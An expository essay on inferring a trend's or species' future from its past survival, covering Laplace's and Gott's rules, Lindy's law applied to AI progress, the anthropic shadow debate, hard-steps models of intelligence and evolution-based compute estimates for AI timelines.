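The investor in van Binsbergen and colleagues' model judged each country partly by its own quiet years and partly by what had happened elsewhere. We can judge a trend the same way. Suppose half of all trends are sturdy, with a 1% chance of ending each year, and half are fragile, with a 10% chance, and nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking at them. Of 1,000 trends that begin together, about 409 sturdy ones and 61 fragile ones will last 20 years, so a trend that has lasted that long is 87% likely to be sturdy. About 370 of the sturdy survivors and 21 of the fragile ones will last another ten years, so a 20-year-old trend has an 83% chance of doing so, whereas a new trend has a 63% chance of lasting its first ten years.

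If only 5% of trends are sturdy to begin with, 41 sturdy trends and 115 fragile ones remain after 20 years, and a survivor has a 49% chance of lasting another ten. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a trend's 20-year run and still put its chances at 83% and 49%, because they assumed different shares of sturdy trends at the start.

Under Bayes's rule, the standard method for updating a belief on new evidence, each unbroken year multiplies the odds that a trend is sturdy by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, and 20 such years multiply them by 6.7. Everyone should accept this factor, but these two people start from different odds. Odds of 1 to 1 become 6.7 to 1, and odds of 1 to 19 become about 1 to 3. The starting odds have to come from somewhere other than the trend's own record.

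### One survivor and a file of survivors

Suppose a historian throws away every trend that broke and gives us one of the survivors at random. With the even starting mix, 409 of the 470 survivors are sturdy, so the trend we get is still 87% likely to be sturdy. We already accounted for the trend having lasted 20 years, so it makes no difference that the historian would have shown us only a survivor.

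The historian cannot learn the starting mix from the file, however, just as we could not learn the surviving stock markets' hazard from their growth rates. The file looks the same whether half of all trends started out sturdy or only 5% did, but the survivors' average hazard in the coming year is 2.2% in the first case and 7.6% in the second. Over the next ten years, about 17 of every 100 survivors would break in the first case and about 51 in the second.

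Stambaugh (2011), in *Inference About Survivors*, drew a similar distinction for investment returns. Stambaugh simulated ten-year records for assets with a volatility of 15% a year and true expected returns spread evenly between −20% and 20%, then deleted every asset whose total return over the ten years was below −10%. Survivors whose records showed 5% had true returns that also averaged 5%, so their records needed no correction, even though survivors with a true return of 5% had records that averaged 6.3%.

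Both results are correct. Records of 5% come about equally often from lucky assets with lower true returns and unlucky assets with higher ones, and the cut-off removes none of these records because it deletes only much worse ones. The 6.3% figure is a prediction of the record from a known true return, whereas an investor knows the record and wants to estimate the true return.

A survivor's record needs correcting if the assets that didn't survive carry information about the survivor's true return. In a second simulation, Stambaugh paired assets and kept only the better performer. When the two true returns were independent, the survivor's record was again the right estimate. When the two assets had the same unknown true return, the investor had to subtract 2.7 points, because the survivor had probably been lucky. Subtracting the average survivorship bias is therefore right only if the surviving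 and non-surviving assets had the same expected return. Published estimates of that bias run from under 0.5 to nearly 2 points a year for mutual funds and from 2 to 3 points for hedge funds, and subtracting them from a surviving fund's record usually corrects too much.

Stambaugh's investor starts with almost no idea of what returns are normal. An investor who knew that true returns of 15% are rare would estimate a true return below 15% from a 15% record, whether or not anyone had removed the failures from the data. The equivalent for trends is knowing the starting mix.

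### Laplace's rule

In practice, nobody knows the hazards or how many trends have each one. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace suggested a way to reason from this kind of ignorance, which Ord (2023) relates to lifespans in *The Lindy Effect*. Someone draws balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds black and white balls in unknown proportions. Laplace treated every proportion as equally likely at the start. After n white balls in a row, the chance that the next one is black is then 1/(n + 2), or 4.5% after 20 white balls.

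The years of a trend are not separate draws, and the choice of unit changes the answer. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine a region that has had no earthquake for ten years. If we count the decade as one draw, the chance of another quiet decade is 67%. If we count ten yearly draws, it is 52%. The two seismologists start from different beliefs without noticing it, since before any data the first gives a quiet decade a 50% chance and the second gives it 9%. Dividing time ever more finely brings the answer to 50%, and in general the chance that a run of t years lasts another s years is

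t/(t + s).

We can reach the same formula by treating the hazard h as constant but unknown, with every value equally likely. A trend with hazard h lasts t years with probability exp(−ht), and summing this over all values of h gives 1/t. The same sum for t + s years is 1/(t + s). Dividing this by 1/t gives t/(t + s), the probability that a trend already t years old lasts another s years.

A trend need not become safer as it ages. Ord compares it to a radioactive material of unknown half-life, which decays at a constant rate while the observer grows more confident that the rate is low. In the sturdy-and-fragile example, too, each trend's hazard stays constant, and the average hazard falls because the fragile trends drop out.

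The table gives the chance of lasting another ten years under the two starting mixes and under the formula.

| Years already lasted | Half of trends sturdy at the start | 5% sturdy at the start | t/(t + s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75% | 42% | 50% |
| 20 | 83% | 49% | 67% |
| 40 | 89% | 74% | 80% |
| 100 | 90% | 90% | 91% |

The starting mix matters a lot for a trend that has lasted 20 years and hardly at all for one that has lasted a century. The last column keeps rising towards 100%. The other two never go above 90%, because even a sturdy trend has a hazard of 1%. Ord shows that the extra life expectancy that comes with age eventually fades if the hazard can't be arbitrarily close to zero. It also disappears if the hazard rises exponentially, as it does for people late in life.

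### Gott's argument from a random moment

*Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (Gott, 1993) reached the same formula by another route. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts how the idea came to Gott, an astrophysicist, when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so it was equally likely to fall anywhere in the Wall's lifetime and had a 50% chance of falling in the middle half. At the start of that middle half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

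By the same reasoning, the 95% range for the future is 1/39 to 39 times the length of the past. Gott applied this to the human species, which is about 200,000 years old, and estimated that it would last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. The chance that the future is at least Y times as long as the past is 1/(1 + Y). This equals t/(t + s), where t is the length of the past and s = Yt. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) confirms that one of Gott's conclusions is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule, but rejects his reasoning for it.

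Gott later tested the 95% range on the 313 world leaders who were in power on 27 May 1993. With one case still undecided, the range had held for 94.55% of them. Any snapshot of a population should give about this result, because at a random moment roughly 95% of people are in the middle 95% of their lives. Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that the random-moment argument proves only this, and that it has no bearing on a particular leader once we know how long that leader has been in office.

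To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues in December 1999. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of living to twice its age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live that long. Gott declined, explaining that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the list. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had doubled its age.

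Once we know something's age, the forecast depends entirely on our earlier beliefs about how long such things last, with lifespans shorter than its current age ruled out. Gott's formula follows only if we start out believing that the chance of surviving to any age is inversely proportional to that age. Caves shows that this is the right starting belief for someone who can identify no natural time scale. This belief also results from treating every hazard rate as equally likely, so Laplace and Gott make the same assumption.

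Philosophers also disagree about whether anybody should reason from such ignorance. Elliott Sober thinks not, and advises people without data to "go out and get some". Monton and Kierland reply, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, by imagining a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been spouting for minutes and another that has been spouting for years. They argue that the visitor should be more surprised to see the second one stop, and that anyone who shares this intuition already accepts some version of the rule. Monton and Roush had called Gott's argument self-refuting in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), but by 2005 Monton thought Gott was mostly right.

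### Lindy's law and seven years of AI progress

In 1982, the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot used the name "Lindy's law" for the idea that a person's past output will on average continue for an equal additional amount. The essayist Nassim Taleb later gave the example that a book in print for 40 years can be expected to stay in print for another 40. Scott Alexander applied the law to AI in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He was answering people who dismiss forecasts of powerful AI because every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, and he listed several forecasters who had called the end of a trend too early.

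Alexander counts about seven years of rapid AI progress, beginning in 2019. If we assume we know nothing else about the field, the chance that the trend lasts two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or about 78%. The chance that it lasts seven more years is 7/(7 + 7), or 50%.

The median is therefore seven more years. Alexander describes the law as a statement about how long a process continues on average, but under this formula the average is infinite, because the chance of lasting at least s more years falls very slowly as s grows. If we cap every run at a hundred more years, the average is 19 years, and if we cap them at a thousand, it is 35.

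Mandelbrot's version concerns the average, and Ord points out that the median and the average can't both equal the age. If the average remaining life equals the age, the chance of lasting s more years is the square of the earlier figure, (t/(t + s))². The chance that AI progress ends within two years is then 40% instead of 22%, and the median time left is 2.9 years. Laplace's and Gott's reasoning supports the median version. Still, people who state Lindy's law loosely may disagree by almost a factor of two about the chance that progress ends within two years.

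The starting date matters even more. Training compute has grown quickly since 2010, and a 16-year run has an 11% chance of ending within two years. Someone who thinks the current trend began in late 2024, with models trained to reason at length before answering, would put the chance at just over half. A trend of unknown cause has no clear starting date, so people may choose one after seeing where the line looks straightest.

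Alexander then argues that those who claim AI will never reach some alarming level should either produce a model of AI progress and explain where existing models go wrong, or explain why they don't default to Lindy's law. This is a fair demand on someone who says the trend is about to stop and gives no reason. But if an alarming level is ten years away at the current pace, Lindy's law gives the trend only a 41% chance of lasting that long, so those who expect it to get there on schedule would need a model too.

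Seven years is also short compared with the run in the earlier example. Seven unbroken years raise the chance of ten more from 63% to 72% if half of all trends are sturdy, and from 38% to 40% if 5% are. In both cases, the forecast depends much more on the assumed share of sturdy trends than on the seven-year run.

### Trends we notice because they lasted

Gott's argument applies only if the observer arrives at a random moment. Gott warned against using it at a friend's wedding to predict, a minute after the vows, that the marriage has less than 39 minutes left, because the guests came to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland give the example of a tour bus that takes visitors to watch a geyser start. When the geyser is still spouting a few minutes later, the visitors can't infer whether geysers last an hour or many years, because they would have seen the same thing either way. If the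 bus had happened to pass a geyser that was a few minutes old, that would have been some evidence that geysers are short-lived.

The growth trends people see are rarely a random sample, because writers and forecasters pick out the ones that lasted. How much this selection matters depends on what the trends have in common, as it did for Stambaugh's assets. If each trend has its own hazard, drawn from a known distribution, a long run is equally strong evidence about a trend's future whether the trend was picked at random or because it survived.

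But suppose that 50 similar trends have the same hazard, which is equally likely to be 1% or 10% a year. If we pick one trend in advance and it lasts 20 years, there is an 87% chance that the hazard is 1%, as before. If somebody instead looks through all 50 afterwards and shows us one that lasted 20 years, we learn almost nothing about the hazard, because even at 10% there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of the 50 lasts that long. The chance that this trend lasts ten more years is then 63%, the same as for a new trend.

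AI progress falls between these cases. Researchers were measuring it before anyone knew how the 2020s would turn out, but the field drew attention partly because it kept improving. The random-moment argument adds little here, and a forecaster who uses the formula is relying on the assumption that every hazard is equally likely.

Even on the day a show closes, the rule predicts that it will run for as long again. This is a weaker objection to the rule, because any forecast that allows for uncertainty will look bad on the last day. Monton and Kierland also show that applying the rule repeatedly is consistent. Under the rule, a geyser that has spouted for 10 minutes has a 1/2 chance of reaching 20, and one that has reached 20 has a 1/2 chance of reaching 40. Multiplying these gives a 1/4 chance of going from 10 minutes to 40, the same as applying the rule once.

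### Should a forecaster ask for a cause first?

All sides agree that knowledge of the process should override Gott's rule. Gott accepted that the rule doesn't apply to a radioactive atom whose decay rate we know, and Alexander writes that the best way to predict a trend is to understand fully what generates it. Even crude knowledge can help. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won baseball's World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005, while Caves got 26% by giving every club the same chance each year. The White Sox won in 2005, but one result is weak evidence for either method.

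Some critics go further and deny that a trend without an explanation is evidence about the future. In an online forum discussion in May 2026, one of them gave the example of the AI company Anthropic, whose revenue had grown 300-fold in three years, from $100 million a year to $30 billion. Another six years at that rate would take it to $2.7 quadrillion a year, about 24 times current world output. Lindy's law gives a three-year run a one-in-three chance of lasting six more years, which is far too high given the size of the world economy. The formula therefore fails badly when a trend is heading towards a limit we can already calculate, though it is much less misleading for forecasts of a few months.

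An unexplained trend may still be useful evidence, despite the critic's example. A defender in the same discussion presented Lindy's law as a broad starting belief, to be revised as people learn about the mechanism. Forecasters who rely on mechanisms alone can usually name the obstacles they see but not the inventions that will get round them. In a 2025 forum exchange, one participant argued that this is why "the curve will keep going up" has been a better forecast than its supporters' reasoning deserved. On this account, the old driver of progress runs out, as the sceptics predicted, but a new one takes over, so the overall curve is a stack of sigmoids. Another participant replied that this doesn't show how long the flat stretches between sigmoids last.

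Others in that exchange asked which set of trends the rule had done well on. One pointed to Spain, where anyone who extrapolated past GDP growth in 2009 would have been badly wrong about the next decade. When someone called forecasts of a slowdown notoriously bad, another replied that the growth rate of world population peaked about 60 years ago. They also disagreed about AI's record. One participant said that research had stalled for long periods, and another answered that those "winters" are hard to find on a graph of computer chess strength. Funding for AI research and the strength of chess programs are both fair measures of progress, so the number of broken trends depends on which one is counted.

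## Does it matter that nobody could have observed a failure?

The people in that exchange could argue about AI winters and the Spanish economy because records of both exist, but nobody could have recorded a catastrophe that killed everyone. Both sides of the debate over the anthropic shadow accept this, but they disagree about whether it makes the human past a misleading guide to future risks.

### The case for a correction

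In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argue that life's survival on Earth for nearly 4 billion years does not show that events capable of ending it are very rare. Observers can only find themselves on planets that have escaped destruction, so they will look back on a safe past however dangerous the universe is. Tegmark and Bostrom write that our survival does not even seem to rule out a universe in which a typical region is sterilised every 10,000 years and Earth has been extremely lucky.

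In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) extend the argument to disasters that people have some chance of surviving. Their example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but only 50 of those 500 still have inhabitants afterwards. So 550 planets have historians, and 50 of them, or one in 11, find an eruption in their past. In general, if the chance of an eruption is p and the chance of surviving it is q, the frequency among survivors is

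pq/(1 − p + pq).

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.1, this is 0.05/0.55, or 1/11, so the true chance is 5.5 times as high. As q approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record is no guide to the probability of a disaster that leaves no survivors.

They think the bias affects poorly understood hazards that could have wiped out our species or its ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from evidence on Earth. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares all fit this description to some degree. For example, if a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, we would not be here to find traces of it. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem, because astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies and search directly for asteroids near Earth.

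Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a limit on the danger that did not rely on our survival. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late for a habitable planet. If catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe. Earth's late formation therefore suggests that the average time between such catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion years at 99.9%.

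*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that the late-formation argument works only for catastrophes that prevent planets from forming as well as destroying existing ones. Vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light, would do both, but hostile robots would probably only destroy existing planets. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the argument for vacuum decay alone. They put limits on the likelihood of several other dangers by pointing out that no planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years.

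### Why two opposite effects cancel

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic of the eruption example but rejects the conclusion. The example starts with a known chance of eruption and works out what record the survivors will find, whereas scientists have the record and want to know the chance. Thomas argues that the survivors' record is a reliable guide to that chance.

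Suppose geologists find two eruptions in their planet's record of 22 million-year periods, a frequency of 1/11. They know that life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. They want to know whether the chance of an eruption in any period is 1/11, as in the record, or 1/2, as it might be according to the shadow argument.

| | If the chance is 1/11 | If the chance is 1/2 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
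| Life survives all 22 periods | 15% | 0.0002% | 1/11, by 79,000 to 1 |
| Exactly two eruptions, given survival | 1.9% | 28% | 1/2, by 15 to 1 |
| Both | 0.28% | 0.00006% | 1/11, by 5,200 to 1 |

The shadow argument relies on the middle row. Among surviving planets, a record of two eruptions is more typical of an eruption chance of 1/2 per period than of 1/11. But the planet's survival is also evidence, and it favors 1/11 much more strongly, because a planet with an eruption every other period would almost certainly not have survived. Combining the two pieces of evidence gives the same answer as ignoring the shadow and counting eruptions.

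We can see why by taking the facts in a different order. Once the geologists know that there were two eruptions, the chance that neither was fatal is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, whatever the chance of an eruption, so they learn nothing more about that chance from having survived. Thomas says that people who find a shadow effect are neglecting a base rate, because they take the planet's survival as given and forget that it is evidence about the danger.

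The same reasoning applies to disasters that always kill everyone. Survivors will find none in their past, but they should still conclude that such disasters are rare. Thomas compares this to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Someone who sees this should think that the chance of heads is close to zero, though probably slightly above it.

### Centenarians and Martians

Whether survival counts as evidence depends on how we found the survivor. Thomas imagines a researcher called David who finds ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because David looked for people who had lived to 100 and would probably have found some even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had instead picked the ten at random when they were young, and all had lived to 100, that would be strong evidence for the diet. If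 2% of people normally live that long, the chance of all ten doing so is about one in 10¹⁷.

To decide which study humanity resembles, Thomas adds a Martian called Jill. Mars has no extinction risk, so Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, and she could have watched Earth's last inhabitants die. She learns that Earth has had some eruptions, none of which wiped out its inhabitants, and can estimate the chance of an eruption by counting them. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same history. He also knows that he is Jack and not Jill, but this is equally likely whether eruptions are frequent or rare. Jack should therefore reach the same estimate as Jill, even though he could not have observed an eruption that wiped out Earth's inhabitants.

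In this story, Jill is like the David who picked his subjects when they were young, since she watches Earth because it is the planet next door. A Martian who searched millions of planets until she found one with living inhabitants would learn much less from their survival. The shadow's defenders need a reason to think our position is more like that Martian's.

### What the reply assumes

Thomas's argument needs an assumption about self-locating belief, which is belief about who and where one is. The assumption is that, before looking at the record, Jack and Jill give eruptions their true chance of happening, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. This seems obvious, but it conflicts with an equally natural starting point for people who don't know who they are.

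Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the world has 10 people or 100, and somebody called Jacob exists either way. A person who knows only that they exist has a 1 in 10 chance of being Jacob if the world is small and a 1 in 100 chance if it is large. Learning "I am Jacob" therefore favours the small world by ten to one. This means Jacob can match his belief to the coin's true chance before or after learning his name, but not both. Thomas thinks people should match the true chance in ordinary life, when they know who they are. He argues that it would be unfortunate if we couldn't reason about a coin without first working out how it affects the world's population.

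Two other principles dominate the literature. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in some reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should also treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

According to *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an online forum post, the shadow survives under these principles only if there are a very large number of inhabited planets and the reference class is limited to observers at the same point in their planet's history as us. Some planets will then reach the end of the 22nd period whether the chance of eruption is 1/11 or 1/2, and everyone in the reference class lives on one of them. Existing at that time is no longer evidence, so the top row of the table drops out and only the 15 to 1 in favour of 1/2 remains. The same problem arises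 when someone picks a survivor from 50 trends with a shared hazard, because at least one was almost certain to last.

The narrow reference class is hard to justify or even define. It could mean observers living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or 100,000 years after their species learned to speak. If the class includes all observers at every time, the result is the ordinary estimate combined with the doomsday argument, which holds that humanity's future is probably short because we would otherwise be living unusually early in its history. Under the self-indication assumption, the top row counts in full and the anthropic shadow disappears.

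The post also tests the reasoning with a bet. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. The player must then play again and may switch guns. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence about which gun they have has no reason to keep it. But a player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who always switches has about a 0.1% chance. This is a good reason to take survival into account when choosing what to do, though it does not prove that one theory of self-locating belief is correct.

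*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) still assumes the effect is real, and estimates that it shortens the time Earth is likely to remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100. That would probably still leave millions of years, but the paper also argues that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it.

### How much the correction changes

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated a limit on the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes, using the fact that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk is μ, the chance of lasting that long is exp(−200,000μ). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, this chance is about one in a million, so they conclude that the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten, and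 they think the true risk is likely to be lower still.

They then allowed for the possibility that humans needed a long time to become capable of studying their own past. If this required one lucky event that could have happened in any year, the 1 in 87,000 limit rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the 1 in 14,000 limit to about 1 in 12,000, however rare the event is. If the extinction rate were high, only species whose lucky event came early would survive to study their past, and they would find short histories. A long history is therefore still evidence of a low rate.

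The correction becomes large only if a species needs almost exactly 200,000 years to develop science. In that case, every species that studies its past will find a history at least that long. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

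Thomas argues that even then, no correction is needed. The adjusted calculation assumes that humans became observers and measures only the evidence that our age adds. But becoming observers required surviving, which is evidence of a low hazard rate. If we count all the evidence, the time needed to develop science multiplies the likelihood of every hazard rate by the same factor, so the original limits stand.

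Thomas makes the same objection to Tegmark and Bostrom, arguing that their correction for selection effects made the evidence look weaker than it was. With the correction, they estimated that the average wait for vacuum decay is at least 2.5 billion years. Without it, the fact that vacuum decay has not reached us in 13.7 billion years implies an average wait of at least 4.5 billion years at the same confidence level.

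Other species provide a check that doesn't depend on who is right, because we could have observed higher extinction rates among them. Fossil estimates put a mammal species' chance of extinction at no more than about 1 in 560,000 per year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. These figures agree with the limits from our own history.

### Economic collapse leaves witnesses

The anthropic shadow hardly matters for growth forecasts, even if Ćirković and colleagues are right. Their formula implies that a disaster's true probability is at most 1/q times its frequency in the survivors' record, where q is the chance that the disaster leaves survivors. If a disaster kills everyone one time in ten, the record understates its frequency by a factor of at most 1.11. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use an illustrative figure of 0.1% for the chance that a nuclear war causes extinction. At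 that rate, the record would miss at most one nuclear war in a thousand.

Wars, famines, depressions and the fall of states almost always leave survivors, so a dataset that omits these events has ordinary survivorship bias, like one that omits closed stock markets. Even a near-extinction can leave evidence. Some researchers think the Toba eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people, while others point to archaeological sites in South Africa where communities thrived before and after it. They can debate this because the ash and the sites still exist.

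Nobody could have observed human extinction from natural causes, but it is too unlikely to change a growth forecast much. A hazard of 1 in 14,000 a year would lower expected growth by 0.007 percentage points, whereas the 1% hazard in the example of 100 stock markets lowered it by about one point. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues stress that these limits, which are based on 200,000 years of human survival, do not apply to dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI.

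A narrower kind of selection could affect people who forecast AI. People can ask when AI will match humans only after a long period of growth in science and computing, so everyone who asks will find such growth in their past. Thomas's reasoning still applies, since that growth is evidence about the process that produced it even if the forecaster's job depends on it. Historians can also study societies that grew for a while and then stopped, which would be impossible if no observers had survived.

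### Evolution made intelligence once, as far as we know

Observer selection bears more directly on one argument for AI itself. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that because blind evolution produced human intelligence, human engineers should be able to produce it too, and fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) points out that their argument assumes evolution did not need extraordinary luck.

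Shulman and Bostrom contrast two possibilities. Under "non-hard intelligence", brains can improve smoothly from simple nervous systems to human level, and most planets with life produce intelligent beings. Under "hard intelligence", only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life does. In either case, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors. If hard intelligence is true, the evolution of human intelligence was a fluke that engineers may not be able to repeat.

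The principles of self-locating belief diverge much more here than they did for volcanoes. Under the self-sampling assumption, with a reference class of intelligent beings, we were certain to find ourselves on a planet that produced intelligence whether intelligence evolves easily or not, so finding this isn't evidence either way. The self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the world with more observers like us by up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence. Someone with evidence that made it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence is hard to evolve should therefore still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it isn't. The assumption also requires anyone who gives any chance at all to there being infinitely many observers to be certain of it, which many philosophers take as a reason to doubt the assumption.

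Biologists and astronomers have the same dispute about the origin of life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that our existence is no evidence of how easily life begins, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without it. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes Daniel Whitmire's reply that, before life began, Earth was like any other planet with suitable conditions, so life's appearance here is evidence of how easily it begins. This treats Earth like the subjects David picked when they were young, but even if Whitmire is right, Earth is only one data point.

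*Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) calculates how much it matters that nobody could have observed a failure. Suppose that every probability of life on a planet initially seems equally likely, so the average estimate is 50%. An outside observer who picks one planet and finds life there should raise the average to 67%. If there are very many planets, an inhabitant using one common way of weighing observers should leave it at about 50%.

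Some evidence is useful under either principle. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers are guaranteed to find that the steps leading to them occurred, but not that the same abilities evolved elsewhere. Shulman and Bostrom therefore look at animals outside our line of descent. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved memory and tool use. Crows and elephants are also intelligent, and their lines split from ours about 300 million and 100 million years ago. If complex brains were extremely hard to evolve from simple nervous systems, we would not expect to find so many.

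All these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, so evolving a nervous system could still have needed great luck. Octopus or crow brains may also work in ways that can't be scaled up to human level, just as a chess program can beat people at chess but do nothing else. No other living animal has reached human level, but this is weaker evidence that luck was needed than it seems, because humans drove their closest relatives to extinction.

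### Counting the lucky steps

Carter also tried to infer how likely human evolution was from when it happened. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the planet will probably become uninhabitable in about another billion years. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it usually took far longer than planets stay habitable, it would tend to evolve late on the few planets where it evolved at all, as it did on ours. It would be a coincidence if the usual time matched a planet's habitable lifetime, so Carter concluded that intelligence is probably very rare.

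In the resulting model, evolution must complete several hard steps in order. Each would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable, but on a few planets all of them happen in time. The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Assuming 5.6 billion habitable years, of which 4.5 billion have passed, the share of successful planets that would have finished as early as ours is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is 52% for three hard steps, 22% for seven and about 1% for twenty. Evolution is therefore unlikely to have needed dozens of hard steps.

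Timing is much weaker evidence of how hard each step was than of how many hard steps there were. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which somebody has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error, and we hear about the attempt only if every lock is opened. In the attempts we hear about, a lock that takes ten hours on average and one that takes a million years will both have taken about the same fraction of the hour, because slower attempts failed. So the model suggests there were few hard steps but can't rule out one that was almost impossible.

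Under the model, at most one hard step is likely to have happened in the 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor. If the hard steps were the origin of life or of complex cells, AI developers don't have to repeat them, because computers don't need cells.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They suggest that humans appeared late because oxygen and other conditions on Earth first had to reach levels suitable for complex cells, then animals and finally humans. On this account, evolution moved ahead fairly predictably once the conditions for each stage were in place. Some steps may look unique only because other lineages that took them have died out.

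Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved the hard-steps model but have produced an alternative that researchers can test. They also reviewed eight published lists of candidate hard steps, all of which included both the origin of life and the origin of *Homo sapiens*, so the possibility that the final stage was lucky remains a standard part of the model.

Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, keeps the model but adds delays for slow changes to the planet. Photosynthesis that produces oxygen evolved hundreds of millions of years before oxygen built up in the atmosphere, and more than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the spread of large animals. If such changes took up much of Earth's history, improbable evolutionary steps account for less of it. Watson's amended model suggests only two or three hard steps. The strongest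 candidates, oxygen-producing photosynthesis and complex cells, came before nervous systems.

### Evolution as a compute estimate

Some AI timelines use an estimate of how much computation it would take to repeat evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10²⁵ and supposed that a computer would simulate that many over a billion years of evolution. They estimated that finishing in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second, depending on how detailed the simulation of each neuron was. (The figures they list for each neuron give a lower end of about 10³⁴.) The fastest supercomputer in 2012 ran at about 10¹⁶ operations a second. If speeds grew tenfold every 6.7 years, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed, a century of progress would not quite reach 10³¹.

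Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in a 2020 report on AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nervous systems performing about 10²⁵ operations a second for roughly a billion years would perform about 10⁴¹ in total. Cotra gave this figure 10% of the weight among several estimates of the training compute that transformative AI might need. Forecasters often treat it as an upper limit, reasoning that a method known to have worked once should work again.

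Selection matters here because 10⁴¹ is the number of operations needed for one successful run. If only one planet in a million with nervous systems goes on to produce human-level intelligence, a developer repeating evolution should expect to need a million runs, or 10⁴⁷ operations. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the method would become feasible about nine years later than if one run were enough. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, it would never become feasible.

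So the selection effect makes the evolution estimate too low, and forecasts based on it too early. But another error pushes the estimate too high, because evolution was not directed at intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept occurring. Shulman and Bostrom say that engineers might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude by avoiding such waste. We can't tell which error is larger.

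Cotra's report gives the evolution estimate a weight of only 10%, which limits the effect of selection bias. Even if that estimate were useless, removing its contribution would lower the forecast chance of transformative AI by any given date by at most 10 percentage points. Selection bias matters much more for forecasts that treat evolution as a firm upper limit on the compute required, because they depend on evolution on Earth having been typical rather than unusually lucky.

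### Does our survival predict a setback to AI?

The blog post *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applies the shadow to the future. It argues that if advanced AI is close and likely to kill everyone, we should expect a catastrophe that delays it. The argument is that worlds that avoid extinction will contain far more observers than worlds that don't, so we are probably in a world where something keeps fatal AI from arriving on schedule. The main candidates it gives for this catastrophe are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, and an AI-related biological attack that turns the public against the technology.

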